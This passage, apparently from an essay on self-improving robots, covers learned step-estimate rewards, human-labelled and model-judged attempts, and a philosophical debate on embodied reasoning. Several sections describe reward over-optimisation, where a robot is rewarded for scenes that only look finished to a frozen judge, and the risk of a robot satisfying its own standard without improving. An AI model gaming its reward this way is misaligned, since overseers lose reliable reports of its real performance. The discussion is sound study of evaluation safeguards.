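| Results it did not write | Only what users type | Yes, such as program output and stock records | Yes, such as where a block ends up |
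| Independent routes to the same object | No | Sometimes, if its records have separate origins | Yes, if it has several senses and compares them |
| Lasting consequences of its acts | Mostly within one conversation | Yes, though developers can undo some of them | Yes, and people often have to undo them by hand |
| Something of its own to lose | No | No | No |
| Partners to coordinate with | Users and sometimes other models | Users, other agents and outsiders | Mainly the people who supervise it |

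The agent is closer to the robot than to the text-only model in most respects, although only the robot has a body. "Embodiment" is therefore a misleading name for much of what text-only models lack. The robot's clearest advantage is that it has independent ways of getting information about an object, but whether it benefits depends on how it uses them. A system may receive results that contradict its judgement of success and be unable to use them to correct that judgement.

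### Robots that estimate the steps left

Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, built robots that score their own practice. They began with a network that had learned from images and text on the web, and trained it on recordings of people controlling a robot. The network learned to imitate their movements and also to predict how many steps remained until the goal. During practice, one copy of the network controlled the robot and a second copy scored each movement:

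reward = estimated steps left before the movement − estimated steps left after it

If the estimate falls from 40 to 36, the robot earns 4 for the movement. If it then knocks the block away and the estimate rises to 50, the robot loses 14. The attempt counts as a success once the estimate falls to a very small number the researchers have chosen.

Robots had to push blocks together on a real table, following instructions such as "move the blue moon to the red pentagon". About 20 hours of practice, which added only about 3 per cent more episodes of the task, raised their success rate from around 62 per cent to around 87 per cent. Robots that had learned by imitation alone did hardly any better with four times as many demonstrations. One person could look after all the robots, resetting a table when a block fell off or when nobody had shuffled the blocks for five minutes.

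The robots could also practise with an object that was not in any of the demonstrations. Ghasemipour and colleagues replaced the blocks with an artificial banana, which tends to spin when pushed in the wrong place. Two robots practised for about eight hours, and their success rate rose from about 63 to 85 per cent as the policy learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips.

The people who controlled the robot in the recordings in effect defined success. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that the estimate represents the time those people would need to finish from the same position. The robot can still do better than they did. In a simple simulation, the demonstrations went past five other points before heading for the target, and practice soon brought the simulated agent close to the best route. But it found the better route using a measure of progress it had learned from the demonstrations.

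Could such a robot discover that its success detector was wrong? The copy that judges success stays frozen during practice. This stops the robot from changing its standard to suit itself, but it also stops the robot from correcting it. And the score depends on nothing except the estimates. If we ignore the discount that Ghasemipour and colleagues apply to later rewards, the rewards for an attempt add up to

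estimated steps left at the start − estimated steps left at the end

The robot therefore gets the same reward for a scene that only looks finished to the frozen copy as for one that is finished. The researchers report that practice beyond a certain point can lower the success rate, and they suspect that the robot then over-optimises the reward. A robot that judges its performance only by its own score may not detect the decline.

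Their simulated two-armed robot shows that a body may also lack the senses a task requires. It had to push a peg all the way into a socket, but none of its four cameras could see whether the peg had reached the end. The researchers added a small reward whenever it had, so this information came from outside the robot's own judgement. A robot that could feel the peg stop might have detected this itself.

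On the same robot, one camera did pick up something the others missed. When the socket began to slip from the left gripper, only the left wrist camera showed the slip, and only barely. The network's estimate of how many steps were left immediately became less certain. But the network combined the images into a single estimate and didn't use the wrist camera to identify an earlier result as wrong, which Haugeland's test would require.

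### When people label the attempts

The company Physical Intelligence relies on people to say whether an attempt succeeded. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe its method, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The robot attempts a task, and people label the attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts an expert takes over the controls to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns from the labels to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for attempts that fail.
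3. Each action gets a tag, which is positive if the action improved the robot's prospects by more than a set threshold. The expert's corrections always get a positive tag.
4. The robot learns from good and bad actions together, with their tags. When it works, it gets the positive tag as an instruction.

Amin and colleagues tested this on multi-step chores. After learning from its own attempts, the robot completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as before when making double espressos and folding varied laundry, and it failed about half as often. In one run it made espresso for 13 hours.

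The second network can make errors and be corrected. Suppose it predicts success for a nearly folded shirt, but the person watching labels the attempt a failure. The next round of training will lower its prediction for shirts like that one. This is a real response to error, which the frozen detector can't make. But the robot can't check whether the label is right. If the raters always mislabeled dropped cups as served, it would learn to drop cups.

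In another experiment by Amin and colleagues, the robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. They adopted a strict rule that counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and facing up, and after two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time. Nothing about the shirt makes a collar that faces down a mistake. For the robot, correct folding was whatever the raters accepted, just as a correct greeting is whatever Haugeland's villagers accept. The label for an espresso depends partly on conventions too, such as the 200-second limit, but also on whether there is coffee in the cup.

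Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their system isn't fully autonomous, because people label the attempts, step in when things go wrong and reset the scene.

### When another model is the judge

A newer system hands the labelling to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, gave a robot arm eight tasks with cubes, a bowl, a drawer and a mug. The tasks come in pairs that undo each other, such as putting a cube into the bowl and taking it out. Nobody has to reset the table after each attempt, because the robot picks its next task from those that the current scene allows. The model compares a picture from before the attempt with one from after it and decides whether the robot succeeded. Its verdict serves as the reward and also determines what the robot practises, since a task on which the robot has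 done badly in its last 20 attempts gets more weight:

weight = 1 − recent success rate (with a small minimum)

In one run, the robot made 456 attempts in six hours, and people had to intervene 30 times, usually because the robot had dropped something in an awkward position. People who assessed separate attempts found that its average success rate rose from 55 to 71.9 per cent over five runs. The vision-language model's final figure was 70.4 per cent, so the improvement wasn't the result of errors in the model's scoring.

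Fang and colleagues had also tested the judge in advance. The model they chose, GPT-5.6 Terra, agreed with human labels on all of 100 pairs of pictures, and four other models agreed on between 95 and 98. With a perfect score on 100 pairs, the error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. More importantly, people did this check, and the robot had no such check of its own.

A lenient judge would partly hide its own mistakes. Suppose the robot succeeds at a task half the time, and the judge accepts every success but also half of the failures. The recorded success rate will be 75 per cent, so the task will get a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5. The robot will then practise less at the tasks on which the judge is too lenient.

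Its paired tasks could expose such a mistake. If the judge has wrongly recorded that a cube is in the bowl, the robot may next try to take it out, and its gripper will close on nothing. The robot could then withdraw the earlier verdict, as the kitchen robot did with its report about the mug. As Fang and colleagues built it, however, the model only checks the table again to see which tasks are possible, and the mistaken success stays in the record until 20 newer attempts have displaced it. The robot has the equipment to detect the mistake, but it would need a few more lines of software to use what it detects.

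What a robot learns from a judge can also show that the judge is faulty. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends testing a learned reward by the behaviour it produces, which is a stricter test than how accurately it predicts success. In one comparison, robots handled crumpled garments. Three rounds of a method called SPIRAL raised success from 4 attempts in 12 to 8 in 12, while success fell from 4 to 2 under a matched procedure that rewarded only final success. With only 12 attempts, the fall could easily be chance. The comparison still illustrates that an accurate reward can train a robot poorly, for example because it seldom indicates which part of an attempt went wrong.

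If we test a judge by the behaviour it teaches, we need another way to measure that behaviour. Zhou and colleagues include one in their definition of a robot that improves how it improves. The robot has its own procedure for deciding which changes to keep, but any change to that procedure has to pass an independent evaluation, which uses tasks and a scoring rule that the robot can't read, train on or modify. Otherwise the robot could learn to satisfy its own standard without getting any better. Zhou and colleagues conclude that no robot in the literature they surveyed fully meets their definition.

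It is easier to justify calling a physical result independent of the robot's judge than independent of the robot itself. When the gripper closes on nothing, the judge can't change that, even though the gripper is part of the robot. If the robot used such results to overrule its judge, it could discover for itself that it had been accepting failures. People would still have chosen the task, but, as with the machine that counted bricks, they wouldn't decide whether a given attempt had succeeded.

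### Is reason an extra layer?

These robots combine movement skills with a network that learned from text. Philosophers disagree about how to understand a similar combination in people. Ward (2025), in *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, uses Matthew Boyle's distinction between two views of how reason relates to the bodily skills we share with other animals. On additive views, reason is an extra layer that leaves those skills unchanged. On transformative views, which Ward defends, reason changes the skills themselves.

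Ward compares himself with a dog called Nelly. Both can see a doughnut on his desk, and both may go for it. The sight gives Ward a reason to believe that there is a doughnut there and a reason to eat it, and he can ask himself whether the second reason is any good. Nelly can't ask this. His argument against additive views runs roughly as follows:

1. What we see can justify our beliefs and actions, as well as cause them.
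2. It can do so only if it has a form that we could also think about and judge.
3. On an additive view, our bodily dealings with things are of the same kind as an animal's, so they don't have this form.
4. An additive view therefore has to explain how they get converted into something that can serve as a reason, and nobody has explained this.
5. If learning to reason has already changed how we see and act, nothing needs converting.

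Hubert Dreyfus, whom Ward treats as an additivist, described skilled coping as the ground floor that supports the upper storeys of knowledge. His example was the baseball player Chuck Knoblauch, whose throwing deteriorated once he began to attend to how he did it. Dreyfus argued that if Knoblauch's skill already had the form of thought, thinking about it shouldn't have ruined it. John McDowell replied that Knoblauch could have seen the situation in the same form all along, playing well when he let it guide him and badly when he stopped to reflect on it. Ward adds that just as food doesn't have to be eaten to be food, an experience only has to be available for reflection to have that form.

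McDowell's reply works, but it shows only that the transformative view is compatible with the case. Ward's argument depends more on steps 2 and 4. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who favour an additive picture, try to close the gap by appealing to a person's history. Someone who has learned the language and makes out a Dalmatian in a picture of black and white blotches can't help judging that it's a dog. Ward answers that an irresistible temptation to judge isn't a reason to judge. He is right, but part of the difference shows in what someone does. A person who has a reason will give up the judgement when she learns that the blotches are random, whereas a mere temptation might persist.

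A third possibility, which Ward calls deflationism, is that reasoning is just more skill of the same kind. A mathematician's handling of symbols would then differ from an animal's handling of food only in complexity. Ward objects that this leaves out the mathematician's grasp of what counts as a good reason in mathematics, and makes her response to an unfinished proof too much like a moth's response to a light bulb. A deflationist could reply that the mathematician, unlike the moth, goes back and corrects her mistakes.

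### What adding a body to a language model should do

Ward writes about people, who have bodies and skills long before they can give reasons. A language model with a robot attached would acquire these in the opposite order, so applying his distinction to it takes a further step. The additive view here is that the model is already a complete reasoner and lacks only inputs, while the transformative view is that acting and perceiving would change the nature of its reasoning.

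The two views predict different results from an experiment with two copies of one model. One copy controls a robot in a kitchen for several months and learns from what happens. The other copy gets the same amount of training on a written log of everything the robot saw and did. Researchers then take the robot away and question both copies.

If the additive view is correct, the copies should do equally well on questions about the kitchen, provided the log was complete, and neither should handle unrelated matters, such as a dispute over a bill, differently than before. If the transformative view is correct, the copy that acted should treat evidence differently even in conversations about other things. For example, it might be more likely to ask which sentence is mistaken when a story puts one object in two places. A deflationist would expect that copy to have picked up more skills, some of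 which might be useful elsewhere, but would deny that there is a further question about whether its reasoning had changed in kind.

Such an experiment wouldn't end the dispute. An additivist could attribute any difference to something missing from the log, such as how hard the gripper was pressing, and a defender of Ward could attribute the lack of a difference to the robot's isolation. Ward holds that growing up in a culture where people ask for reasons and argue about them changes human skills. He cites the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who explains much of human thinking by what children with fairly simple starting abilities learn from others. So his version of the view doesn't predict that a camera and a gripper would be enough. Miroshnychenko and Beknazarov likewise deny that linking words to images and movements would turn a semi-participant into a full one.

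Current robots don't fit neatly under either view. Physical Intelligence's model has a separate part for producing movements, and during training a block prevents what that part learns from altering the rest of the network. This looks like an added layer, but the rest of the network also learns to predict movements in a coded form, so learning to act does change it. In a simulated block task, Ghasemipour and colleagues found that robots learned much better from a judge trained on images and text together than from one that joined separately trained vision and language networks. This suggests that it matters how early the parts learn together. However, the result concerns how well the judge worked, and an additivist can accept that some added layers integrate better than others.

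A closer test of Ward's view would be whether what a robot sees can serve as its reason for acting. Before it moves, Physical Intelligence's robot produces a short text such as "pick up the coffee cup", and its movements depend on this text. Researchers could ask such a robot why it gripped the cup by the rim, then alter the internal state that had guided the grip. If the grip changed but the explanation stayed the same, the explanation would not depend on what guided the grip. If both changed, and the robot also chose another grip when someone pointed out that the rim was hot, its seeing and its reasoning would be connected roughly as Ward describes.
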